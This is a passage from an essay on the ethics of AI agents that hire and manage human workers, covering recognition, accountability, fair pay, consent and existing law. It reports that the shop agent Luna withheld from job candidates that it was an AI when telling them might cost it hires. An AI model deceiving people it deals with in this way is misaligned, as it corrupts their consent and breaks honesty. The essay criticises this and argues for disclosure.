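3. An AI agent can't do this.
4. So people who take orders only from an agent work without recognition.

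Some philosophers would dispute premise 3, and a worker can't settle it by reading the agent's text messages. But even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the agent is the only possible source of recognition. The shop owner can learn the worker's name, look at the shelves and say thank you. Many warehouse workers never meet the warehouse's owners, so absent owners are an older problem than AI. But an agent makes it much easier for the owner to stay absent, because the owner no longer has to text the worker all evening and can forget that someone is doing the work.

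Missing recognition is also milder than an insult. Nobody feels slighted by a ticket machine, and one evening without esteem does little harm to a person who gets it elsewhere. The lack matters more to people who work for a machine every day. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, five of whom dealt with software that directed work or set the expected decision. One of the five, a crew member at a chain with automated scheduling, missed the contact with managers and colleagues and said "there is so much less interaction." The crew had also learned the job and negotiated exceptions through those conversations. A thank-you note from the owner wouldn't replace what this worker lost, though five interviews are too few to show how common such losses are.

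Working under an algorithm may also make people less helpful to colleagues. In a field experiment described in TUM's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), Armin Granulo and three co-authors paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one group, and a person guided and evaluated the other. The researchers then asked both groups for advice to help other people write slogans. The workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality, although their slogans were about as good.

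In a further study by the same team, people who read about a workplace were less willing to help when an algorithm evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules. Having a human manager use the algorithm didn't remove the effect. Granulo and his co-authors suspect that workers under algorithms feel like objects. Or workers may simply expect an algorithm to give them no credit for kindness. Either way, the experiment measures how workers treat one another, which is weak evidence about whether the algorithm wronged them.

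Outsiders may think less of someone with a machine for a boss. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered studies. In one, 229 full-time American workers rated their standing at work and then imagined an AI in their boss's place. They expected others to respect them less under the AI. Later studies suggested this is because people assume a job must be simple if an algorithm can manage it.

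The last of the five comes closest to testing a modern agent. Jago and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to give people instructions, feedback and money for brainstorming ideas. People managed this way still inferred that they had lower status. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models that now run shops, and the assumption behind the effect may fade as people see AI systems manage harder work.

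The worker loses social rank here, but Gilabert's status-dignity doesn't depend on rank. Workers may still care what other people think, though. That is a reason to tell workers about the agent before they accept the job.

### Who answers for the decision

When a human boss rejects shelves a worker has built, the worker can demand reasons, blame the boss and sometimes shame the boss into paying. An agent can also give reasons, but nobody can usefully punish it, and it has no money to pay damages. If the agent's owner says the agent made the decision, the worker has nobody to blame. Leo XIV's demand that people be able to contest decisions applies here.

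The agent's owner should pay for the harm it does, just as a dog's owner pays for its bites. But the owner may not be able to explain the rejection, since an owner who has read none of the messages knows less about it than the worker does.

Bank employees interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to tell customers whether software had approved or denied their loans, without knowing why. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one employee said. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: a person remains responsible for a decision that a machine now makes. A rule requiring a named person to hear workers' objections could create the same kind of job, unless that person can also see the agent's records and reverse its decisions.

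A small amount of human involvement doesn't reassure people much either. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked people to judge the fairness of several ways of making personnel decisions. An algorithm whose results a human could adjust by 10% seemed about as unfair as an algorithm alone, while a human who was free to consult an algorithm seemed about as fair as a human alone.

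Luna's dismissal of the employee who kept arriving late shows how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs, which called it "Luna's decision to fire the employee" even though it had first asked Luna a leading question, whether this employee was "really the right fit." Luna and the company could each be presented as having followed the other. Legally the matter is simple because Andon Labs was the employer. A stranger hired online by someone's agent may find it much harder to learn whom to hold responsible.

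Agents do have one advantage here because their messages stay on file, while a human boss can forget or deny what they said about the shelves. The reasons an agent gives may not be what produced its decision, but a reviewer can at least compare them with the photographs and the grounds stated in advance.

The file also makes it possible to look at many decisions together, which the chain's crew wanted. One crew member asked Lee and colleagues why the same coworker was always at the bar, and a reason for one day's assignment wouldn't have answered that. Similarly, an agent might give a plausible reason each time it rejects a newcomer's work, and only the full list of its decisions would show that it rejects newcomers three times as often as anyone else. The marketplace has that list and individual workers don't, so the marketplace should have the duty to check for such patterns.

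### Power and patience

Anderson and Pettit object to unchecked power whoever holds it. Human bosses face at least some informal checks because they get tired of watching people, dislike confrontations, and may feel sorry for someone. An agent can watch workers through a camera all day without getting tired, and dealing with an angry worker isn't unpleasant for it.

But human bosses are often arbitrary. They have moods and favorites, and some enjoy giving orders. An agent might well be more patient, as Luna was during its months of warnings. The part-timer who told Pirate Wires that this was his easiest job yet thought his former colleague was unreliable, so the dismissal didn't unsettle him either. He was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money. That worry is sensible, because he would lose his job if the shop closed, however kind his boss was.

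But much of this patience was forgetfulness. The Star reports that under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days should have led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could end in dismissal. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna tightened the handbook's phone rules after seeing a security camera image of an employee using a phone during a slow hour. "Wow, it feels dystopian," Petersson recalled thinking. An employee could not have predicted that Luna would tolerate months of lateness but tighten the phone rules over a single image.

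Changing an agent's underlying model could also change how it treats staff overnight. Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. The Star reports that Luna runs on Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan reports that it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of them may be wrong, or the shop may have switched models. Staff who rely on an agent to treat them well have no say in when its owner updates it. That is a strong reason to write the limits down, even for people who prefer an agent to their last human boss.

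Another check on human bosses is that people get angry when they feel underpaid. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI manager weakens this reaction. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to work in a virtual factory. Each had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

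The human managers, who were skilled players, gave the top rating 46% of the time. An AI manager that followed rules based on human principles of evaluation gave it 1% of the time, and average pay fell from 29 cents a round to 18. Yet the AI's workers thought their evaluations were just as fair as the human managers' workers did, and they stayed just as motivated. When a human manager delivered ratings after getting the AI's advice, workers again felt that a rating below their own estimate was unfair.

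Even if the human managers were too generous, the AI manager paid well below what its workers thought their skill was worth. The players had also rated themselves, and paying everyone by those ratings would have averaged about 28 cents, though players may overrate themselves. The workers didn't mind the low pay much, which Dong and colleagues call "silent exploitation." But when a harsher AI manager, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, cut pay by 60%, its workers found it less fair and lost motivation.

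The players were mostly young men earning small sums over about 40 minutes, and neither AI manager was a language model. Still, the finding suggests that complaints may be a less reliable sign of unfair treatment under an AI boss than under a human one. A marketplace that relies on complaints would miss an agent that underpays everyone slightly, so it could instead compare what agents and human hirers pay for similar work.

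### Experiments on fairness

Other experiments had different results, partly because the algorithm did different things in them. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers walk along the shelves and collect the items on a list. Half of the workers received their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm and half from a person, though the same rule produced all the lists. Those who received lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and worked 15.6% to 17.9% faster.

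UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the experiment had only 50 workers, which the researchers called a small number, although a second field experiment gave similar results. The largest gains came from workers who cared most about fairness. A likely explanation is that a person handing out lists might favor some pickers, while nobody suspects a machine of doing so.

Newman and colleagues found the opposite for judgments of people. In one of their studies, 197 students read about a yearly performance review that covered sales figures and a video in which employees explained their work. Some read that a manager conducted the review, others that an algorithm did. On a seven-point scale, students rated the manager's review 4.35 for fairness on average and the algorithm's 3.87, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. They felt that the algorithm would reduce them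 to a number and miss the context. In a field experiment with 1,654 employees, algorithmic decisions also lowered employees' commitment to the large organization they worked for.

In another study, Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview for an evaluator. Telling them in detail what the evaluator would look for made a human evaluator seem fairer, but it didn't make an algorithm seem fairer. So an agent that explains its standards in advance may give workers the explanation they are owed without convincing them that it can apply those standards well.

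The warehouse and performance review findings are consistent if people want impartiality when someone divides up interchangeable tasks and understanding when they are being judged. The shelving agent does some of both. It can check whether a shelf is level without understanding the worker, but it needs that understanding to decide whether an illness excuses a missed Friday deadline.

Workers' feelings about an algorithm don't show how well it manages, either. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The assignments themselves differed, whereas in the Alibaba experiment only the apparent source of the lists did. The algorithm's assignments lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, so the managers' discretion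 had some value.

People also seem to expect management by AI to be worse than they find it. For *Toward human-centered AI management* (2024), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 488 people in the UK, and 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The researchers then hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to take a personality test. Either a researcher or an algorithm judged whether each person had taken the test seriously and so earned a $1.30 bonus. The researchers deliberately made some of these verdicts wrong. Motivation, performance and perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm, and conscientious workers who wrongly lost the bonus resented it equally under both.

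That last result seems at odds with the Minecraft experiment, where an AI manager's low ratings caused less resentment. The difference may be due to how sure people were that the judgment was wrong. Someone who answered 100 questions carefully knows that "not serious" is false, while a player rated intermediate may wonder whether the manager is right. If so, an agent could most easily get away with underrating work whose quality is hard to judge.

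People may respond to AI differently again when they work for a good cause. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. Evaluation by AI lowered effort by 11% to 14% among volunteers who weren't very committed to begin with.

There is still little direct evidence about language-model bosses. Apart from the GPT-3 study, it consists mainly of accounts from places like Andon Labs' shops and of imagined scenarios. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), for instance, reports on workshops in which 23 managers and workers invented scenarios about AI agents standing in for a manager. Such workshops are useful for learning what people worry about, but people's predictions about AI bosses have often been wrong.

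### What feeling disrespected can show

A worker can be disrespected without feeling it. Someone who thinks secret filming is wrong won't change their mind if they learn that most people never notice the camera. Similarly, the man whom Bengt secretly watched may have been disrespected even though he had no complaints, and the Minecraft players may have been too, even though they accepted pay below their own estimates.

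People can also feel disrespected when nobody has wronged them. A man who resents taking orders from a woman may sincerely feel humiliated, even though she has done him no wrong. The Alibaba workers rated the two processes very differently even though both assigned lists by the same rule, so their ratings must have reflected more than the rule.

These feelings still matter, because being miserable at work is bad for people whether or not anyone has wronged them. They also bear on dignity in Rosen's account, which concerns what an action expresses, and that depends partly on how people generally take it. Seating a guest next to the kitchen door is an insult only where people understand it as one. If nearly everyone took a rejection by software as a sign of contempt, an owner who knew this and used software anyway would be expressing contempt, or at least indifference. The experiments don't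 show a common understanding like this. Warehouse pickers preferred the machine, students preferred the manager, and the Mechanical Turk workers showed no clear preference.

The three arguments show that an owner who uses an agent can more easily fail to recognize the worker, explain a decision or notice a complaint. They don't show that an agent wrongs a worker merely by giving the orders. Most of the necessary rules already apply to human hirers, and a person should have the records and the power to reverse decisions. The main new rule is that the worker should know about the agent.

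### Telling the worker

A specific version of the rule would require the agent to say that it is an AI, and name the person or company it acts for, before the worker accepts the job. The agent must do this without being asked, since most people wouldn't think to ask a polite voice on the phone whether it is human.

Luna's hiring shows why the rule can't leave disclosure to the agent's judgment. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarizes Andon Labs' own account, Luna chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This fails O'Neill's test, since Luna withheld the fact because candidates might have said no.

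A serious objection is that a worker's likely refusal can't be enough to create a duty to tell them who they would be working for. A bigoted worker might refuse to work for a Black shop owner, but the owner has no duty to announce their race so that bigots can stay away. Perhaps people who dislike AI bosses are merely prejudiced, too.

Unlike the owner's race, the fact that the hirer is an AI affects the terms of the job. An AI may watch the worker without a break, it can't walk over and see that the wall is crooked, and someone else must hear any appeal. A worker may also want to be more explicit with software than with a person who has hung shelves before. A fair-minded worker could want to know for these practical reasons. None of them applies if the owner uses an AI model only to correct the spelling in their messages, which suggests that the rule shouldn't require the owner to mention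 it in that case.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan warned that finding no difference between human and AI management doesn't justify concealing the AI. Some hirers would object that disclosure needlessly puts off good workers, since the experience often turns out better than workers expect. An agent that expects a worker to be pleasantly surprised can say so and let the worker decide.

RentAHuman could handle much of this itself instead of leaving it to the agent. Its server already records whether a posting came through a programmatic channel, and the site could display that next to the job. The label would sometimes be wrong, but workers would learn more from it than from the field that posters fill in themselves.

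### What the law already requires

Legislators have made several of these duties specific, mostly for companies that manage many people. The most detailed text is the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, number 2024/2831, which protects people who work through digital platforms even if they are self-employed. Among its rules are these:

- The platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day at the latest, about its automated monitoring and decision-making.
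- It may not use such systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while they are not working or offering to work.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- If the platform refuses to pay for finished work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review of such a decision, a reply must come within two weeks.

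These rules pass the test for a specifiable constraint, but they suit a one-evening job less well. The shelving worker's first working day is also the last, so a notice about the camera could arrive after the worker had accepted the job and travelled to it, and two weeks is a long time to wait for $120.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a worker there can't simply sue a private platform for breaking the directive, because a directive alone generally doesn't give one private party rights against another.

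The directive doesn't bind the shop owner, who is a customer and not a platform. It defines a digital labor platform as a person or company that provides a service at a customer's request, organizes paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. RentAHuman might qualify, because it matches people with jobs, holds the money and settles disputes rather than just displaying advertisements. But when the owner's agent rejects the shelves, the decision comes from software the customer supplied, not from the platform's. The directive was written with companies like Uber in mind, where the platform's own system sets the terms.

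In June 2025, delegates to the International Labour Conference, the yearly assembly of the UN's labor agency, decided to draft a binding convention on platform work, and that draft also placed its main duties on platforms.

American states have concentrated on employers. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. Illinois, by contrast, has a notice rule in force. Some laws that have little to do with employment come closer to the shelving job:

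| Law | What it requires | Does it reach the shelving job? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Employers must tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal | Probably not, because the worker is not an employee |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | People can ask for human review of many fully automated decisions that affect them significantly | Perhaps, if losing $120 is significant enough; not if a private person hires for their own home |
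| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious | Yes, in the EU, and it doesn't matter who the owner is |
| California's 2019 law on bots | Nobody may use an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale of goods or services | Perhaps, if the agent pretends to be human online; a phone call like Bengt's is probably outside it |

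The AI Act's rule works for a one-off job because the duty falls on the supplier, who can build the disclosure in once for millions of users. A private person who hires somebody twice a year is unlikely to read a directive. The same approach could cover other duties that software can carry out by itself, such as telling workers about the camera or stating the grounds for rejection in advance.

An AI agent can't supply a human reviewer. If a private person's agent wrongly rejects a shelving job done in that person's home, the worker can complain to the marketplace, if there is one, or sue for breach of contract. Few people would go to court over $120, and hardly anybody would at RentAHuman's usual prices.

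## The view that a worker's consent is enough

Some philosophers and economists would consider most of these protections unnecessary. The shelving worker is an adult who can read an offer and turn it down. On the market-consent view, terms are acceptable if the worker agreed to them without force or fraud, so an openly stated $50 is as acceptable as $120. Leo XIII rejected this view because need drives people to accept bad terms. Its defenders agree that this happens, but they see need as a reason to leave poor people more offers to choose from.

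### The case for leaving the choice to workers

The worker knows whether the rent is due, how tiring the week has been and what else they could do that evening. The agent and the company that trained it have almost none of this information. If the worker takes $50 for the shelves, it's good evidence that they would rather have the money than the evening. A rule against offering $50 could remove the option they would have chosen.

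*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) makes this case for much harsher jobs, in sweatshops where poor people work long hours in bad conditions for low wages. Zwolinski gives workers' choices moral weight for two reasons. A choice can express someone's autonomy, as the choice of a religion does, and other people should respect it even if they think it unwise. It also shows what the person prefers, even when somebody has unjustly narrowed the options. Zwolinski imagines two kidnappers who each ask a prisoner which of two meals she would like. One serves the meal she asks for, and the other deliberately serves the one she didn't want. Both wrong her by holding her prisoner, but the second also wrongs her by ignoring her answer. Similarly, poverty may leave workers with only bad options, and closing the factory takes away the one they liked best. Zwolinski concludes that, other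 things being equal, it is wrong to take that option away by a ban, a boycott or regulation so costly that the factory moves.

A kidnapper who serves the meal his captive prefers still wrongs the captive, and Zwolinski accepts that his own argument has a corresponding limit. He argues about what governments and boycotters should do, and doesn't try to show that the factory owners treat their workers permissibly.

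Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, goes further and argues that valid consent removes the wrong from an unfair deal. Ferguson considered selling an old smartwatch, worth about $75, to a neighbor for $20, but ended up giving it to her. Someone who may give a watch away or sell it for $75 may surely also sell it for $20, and Ferguson thinks the same is true of labor. On this view, the shelving worker may put up the shelves as a favor or charge $120, so they may also agree to $50, and an owner who pays $50 does not wrong them.

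One could object that a person accepting a bad bargain wants more money, unlike a person doing a favor. Ferguson replies that hirers often can't tell the two apart, so whether a hirer had done wrong would be a matter of luck. This is a reasonable defense of a shopkeeper who has never met the worker.

A critic may still say that someone who needs the money has no real choice. Robert Nozick answers in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this depends on why the person's options are limited. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on who is most desirable. The most desirable man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. They may both have hoped for someone else, but nobody has forced them, because the other 50 people had a right to marry as they did. Nozick says the same of workers whose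 options shrink because other people act within their rights.

This answer is weaker if the shelving worker is short of money because an earlier client cheated them. That client had no right to limit the worker's options, so Nozick can't call the choice voluntary on the same grounds. An agent that has read only the worker's profile can't tell whether the worker was cheated.

The case for consent also assumes that a new offer adds to people's existing options, but Zwolinski acknowledges that it may not. Factories can drive local producers out of business or suppress unions. A 2000 Salvadoran government report found no union with a collective contract at any of 229 export factories. Agents could have a similar effect on odd jobs. If every shop owner in a town starts hiring through agents that offer $50 for a set of shelves, a worker who used to earn $120 for the same job loses that option.

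Nozick also has an answer to Schwartz's complaint about fragmented work. If more varied jobs raise output, owners will create them out of self-interest. If they lower output, workers who want variety can accept less pay. Suppose that splitting the shelving job among four people costs $50 and that one person would do all of it for $60. Anyone who values the variety at $10 or more could offer to do the whole job for $50. If nobody does, Nozick would infer that nobody values the variety that much.

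But someone who sees only a posting for drilling four holes can't offer to build the shelves, because they don't know about that job. The inference also depends on $10 being the same sacrifice for everybody, but a retired hobbyist can give it up more easily than someone behind on the rent.

### Why a low offer seems no worse than none

The shop owner could have decided to do without shelves, and nobody would have blamed them. Alan Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996) shows why this makes low pay surprisingly hard to criticize. Berkey (2016), in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning, which looks like this for an offer of $60:

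1. The owner may hire nobody.
2. At $60, the owner gains $140, the worker gains $10, and the worker agrees.
3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. Anything that is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible.
5. So the owner may hire the worker for $60.

Philosophers call step 3 the non-worseness claim. It applies to every price between $50 and $200, and some versions also require that the deal harm no one else. Wertheimer rejected the claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt it. But concern for the worker is an awkward reason to reject it, because the worker would rather gain $10 than nothing.

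Even if the argument works, it has limited relevance to what an agent should offer, because it only compares $60 with no deal. The agent could also offer $120. The owner would still come out $80 ahead, so should prefer paying that to going without shelves. Since the worker could have the job at either price, an agent that offers $60 is just keeping another $60 for the owner.

A defender can say that the owner is entitled to keep the money. That may be right, but the argument then rests on the owner's right to the money and no longer on what is good for the worker.

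### How to divide $150

The deal creates a gain of $150, so an equal split would give each side $75, at a price of $125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample to using equal division as the standard. A lost hiker in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, 99.9% of the gain goes to the hiker, so by that standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

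An equal split also takes the worker's minimum of $50 as given. If the same worker had savings, they might want at least $100, which would raise the midpoint to $150. So the worker gets $25 less because they are poor, even under a rule that sounds fair.

The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the price that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured by how much it matters to the person who gets it. If every dollar matters equally to both sides, the product at price *p* is (200 − *p*) × (*p* − 50), which is highest at $125. But the first few dollars usually matter most to someone who is short of money. If the value of the worker's gain grows with its square root, the price under Nash's rule falls to $100. The worker gets less because having no deal would be worse for them. That is an odd standard of fairness, though it may describe how bargaining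 goes.

Wertheimer preferred the price that a competitive market would produce if both sides were well informed and neither took special advantage of the other's difficulties. For the shelves, the customary $120 is a reasonable estimate if the town has enough carpenters and clients. An agent can look that figure up, which is a considerable advantage over the alternatives. Applying the standard still requires a view of which pressures are unfair. For example, someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but hardly anyone would say the seller wronged them.

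### What the critics have to accept

*The Exploitation of Work* (2016) explains that philosophers disagree about when it is wrong to benefit from workers' vulnerability. Every answer to the non-worseness claim has a drawback.

Jeremy Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) bases its answer on the Kantian duty to help others. Snyder argues that hiring someone limits our freedom to choose whom to help and how much. Employers must therefore give up as much of their gain as they reasonably can, until their workers can meet their basic needs. The Kantian owner can't fulfill this duty by sending the extra $70 to a food bank, because the owner now owes that help to the worker.

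Snyder must therefore accept that someone who offers a poor person a job owes them more than someone who ignores them. Zwolinski objects that this is unfair to the hirer, who is already doing more than anyone required. Snyder's view also has the same problem as Leo XIII's wage floor, since one evening's pay can't cover somebody's basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an apple whose price has to meet the seller's needs. It's unclear whether the price should cover a day's needs or a year's, or whether it should fall if the stall sells more apples.

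Mikhail Valdman argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) that wrongful exploitation is taking excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. This fits the case of the desert hiker well. On this view, offering $50 for shelves may not be wrong, because the worker might reasonably ignore the message and look for another job. The same offer could be wrong if the worker will be evicted tomorrow. Valdman's view therefore requires judging each worker's alternatives as well as the price. Instructing an agent to follow it would create a bad incentive to avoid learning about workers' troubles, because the agent could then pay less without any record of wrongdoing.

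Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, describes a choice that seems to face all these critics. If it's wrong to exploit people even when they consent, it seems to follow that we should leave them to suffer instead. To avoid that conclusion, we seem to need a very demanding duty to help vulnerable people in the first place. If an owner absolutely refuses to pay more than $50, for example, either we tell the owner to hire nobody, though the worker would prefer the job, or we say that the owner had a duty to offer a needy stranger work on good terms. Horton thinks critics can avoid this choice.

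A similar puzzle arises about charity. Most people think it is permissible to give nothing, yet it seems wrong to give to a wasteful charity that does some good when a better one is available. Horton holds that the two puzzles need different answers, while Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, proposes one answer to both. One difference is that switching to a better charity may cost the donor nothing, whereas raising the worker's pay from $50 to $120 costs the owner $70. But the owner would still be $80 better off than if they hired nobody, so they can't object that paying fairly would make hiring the worker a loss.

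Berkey questions the assumption that only the person who accepts a bad deal can complain about it. Suppose a man has one dose of a drug, which cost him $10, and ten people will die without it. He gives it to one of them in exchange for 90% of her future income. He has exploited her, but the other nine, who begged for the same deal, die. Berkey concludes that they have at least as strong a complaint as she does. Similarly, if 40 people apply for the $50 shelving job, it would be strange if the hiring wronged only the person who got it. But the man with the drug had a duty to give it to one of the ten at a reasonable price. Someone who thinks shop owners have no duty to hire anybody can accept Berkey's conclusion about the drug without accepting a similar conclusion about the shelving job.

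The most useful reply for the design of agents comes from Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. Faraci defends what he calls the Reasonable View: a hirer may act wrongly by paying too little, even though outsiders shouldn't do anything that would lead the hirer to withdraw the offer. A bad deal can have better results than no deal and still be a wrong act. Most people already accept something similar about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. The results would be better, but the surgeon still may not do it. Anyone who takes this way out has to accept that morality is about more than producing the best results. (Faraci thinks that even some people who judge acts by their results can hold the Reasonable View.)

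An AI agent makes Faraci's distinction between hirers and outsiders harder to apply. The company that writes the agent's specification is an outsider to the shelving job, and a strict wage floor in the specification could end the deal. But the agent sets the offer on the owner's behalf, so its choice between $50 and $120 is the hirer's choice. Someone who holds the Reasonable View could want the agent to pay fairly and still oppose a rule that would make it cancel the job.

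### Whether better terms cost jobs

Zwolinski's argument against regulation partly depends on the prediction that higher standards will leave fewer people with work. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse tested this prediction in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010). During the 1990s, activists campaigned against conditions in Indonesian factories that supplied brands such as Nike. Harrison and Scorse compared how wages and employment changed after the campaigns began at two groups of factories: foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted regions and industries, and other factories. Real wages rose a great deal at the targeted factories. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

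*Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, by the economist John Horton (not the philosopher Joe Horton), reports an experiment closer to the shelving job. An online labor marketplace randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to firms that posted jobs. Firms with a minimum hired somewhat fewer people and paid them more. They also bought substantially fewer hours of work, partly because they chose more productive workers, who finished sooner. So a novice who would have got the shelving job at $50 may lose it to an experienced carpenter at $120.

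So Zwolinski's concern is legitimate, though neither study found that higher pay eliminated most of the work. An agent can also prevent some of this loss where a minimum wage can't, because the agent may know what a job is worth to its principal. It could follow this rule: "Offer the customary price unless the principal would rather cancel the job than pay it. In that case, tell the worker that the offer is below the customary price." If the shelves are worth $200 to the principal, the agent offers the customary $120. If they are worth $100, the worker still gets a lower offer and can decide whether to take it.

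Under this rule, no job has to disappear because of the price, although a better carpenter may still replace a novice. The rule's main weakness is that it would give owners a reason to lie to their own agents about how much they would pay. An auditor could catch some of these lies by checking whether an owner who claimed a limit of $60 later paid $120 for the same work.

### What makes consent valid

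Anyone who relies on consent has to explain which agreements count, because even a mugging victim agrees to hand over a wallet. Ferguson argues that fraud, coercion and some kinds of pressure make consent invalid, but that an unfair price alone does not, because it doesn't interfere with the worker's ability to think about the offer.

The secret camera plainly makes the worker's consent invalid at $50, because they would have refused the job if they had known about it. The case is less obvious at $120, because they would still have taken the job, but for $10 more. If we should respect bargains because people may set their own price for their work, hiding a fact that affects the price undermines the bargain. O'Neill's argument against deception leads to the same conclusion.

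This principle needs a limit, because the owner's willingness to pay $200 is also a fact that would make the worker ask for more. If the agent had to reveal it, there would be little left to bargain over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may fairly profit from some kinds of knowledge, as professors do. A sensible rule would require disclosure about the job but not about the other side's bargaining position. The worker should know what they will do, what will happen to them and what they will get, but needn't know the most the owner would pay.

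Monitoring counts as part of the job. So does the purpose of a task if it changes what the worker is taking part in, as when a client wants photographs of a back door to plan a burglary. Payment terms matter too. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agent will reject good work, a $50 task pays $40 on average, and the worker would turn that down.

Zwolinski also prefers disclosure to bans. Some factory workers may not know about the dangers of the job, but he quotes the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, who writes that "ignorance as such is not an irremediable state". Companies can tell workers more, and legislators can strengthen the law on disclosure. An agent can inform workers far more easily than a factory manager can, since it already has the terms in writing.

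Software can easily put workers under pressure. Ferguson describes a new PhD who must choose between two academic jobs. A few weeks is enough time to decide, but a demand for an instant answer could make consent invalid. An agent that gives a worker 30 seconds to accept an offer has much the same effect. A clear rule would be to keep every offer open for at least an hour, except in real emergencies such as a burst pipe. Force is simpler to address, because the rule against using earned pay as leverage already covers the threat that an agent could most easily make.

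Some philosophers add that consent requires an acceptable alternative. Serena Olsaretti, for example, argues that people don't choose voluntarily if they do something only because they have no acceptable alternative. This would explain why a desperate worker's agreement to $50 is suspect, but it would also make the same worker's agreement to $120 or $200 just as involuntary. The condition identifies a real misfortune but doesn't show which offers are wrong. In Ferguson's narrower version, the worker's lack of alternatives invalidates consent if the hirer has a duty to help them and threatens not to. A doctor at a roadside accident may have such a duty, but a shop owner looking for shelves usually doesn't.

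Several rules from the dignity traditions therefore follow from consent alone. Others turn into a duty to warn.

| Rule | What the market-consent view requires |
|---|---|
| Disclose the camera | The same |
| Say that the hirer is an AI | The same, if it would affect the worker's answer or price |
| State the wage, who owes it and when | The same |
| Reject work only on stated grounds | State the grounds, or warn that the hirer may reject the work for any reason |
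| Name a person who hears objections | Warn the worker if there is nobody |
| Let the worker leave midway | Whatever the two sides agreed |
| Don't insult the worker | Nothing, unless the agreement covers it |
| Pay a living wage or the customary price | Nothing |

The warnings might protect workers more than they seem to, since few carpenters would accept a posting that said "We may reject your work for any reason, and nobody will hear your appeal." But a worker who badly needs the money might accept it, and that would be permissible under the market-consent view. The view is also stricter than current practice in some respects. The RentAHuman postings that came through programmatic channels were all marked "human", and any that an agent posted would violate the view's standard if the worker cared whether the poster was human.

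### Offers tailored to each worker

People who hire usually have to guess the lowest pay a worker would accept. An AI agent may be able to estimate it from the worker's profile, past bids and remarks about overdue rent. It can also bargain with a thousand people at once and learn from every refusal.

Suppose an agent, or several running the same model, has 1,000 shelving jobs to fill, each worth $200 to an owner. There are 1,000 workers, and the lowest pay they would accept is spread evenly from $50 to $150. If the agent must offer everyone the same pay, the owners profit most at $125, and 750 people accept. If it knows each worker's minimum, it can offer each worker exactly that amount.

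| | Same price for everyone | Each worker's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 750 | 1,000 |
| Owners' total gain | $56,250 | $100,000 |
| Workers' total gain | $28,125 | $0 |

Tailored offers put 250 more people to work and raise the total gain by $15,625. All the deals are voluntary, but the workers as a group lose everything they used to gain, and the extra 250 are no better off than if they had stayed home. An agent could add a dollar to each offer so that everyone benefited, but this would hardly satisfy anyone who cared about the workers' share.

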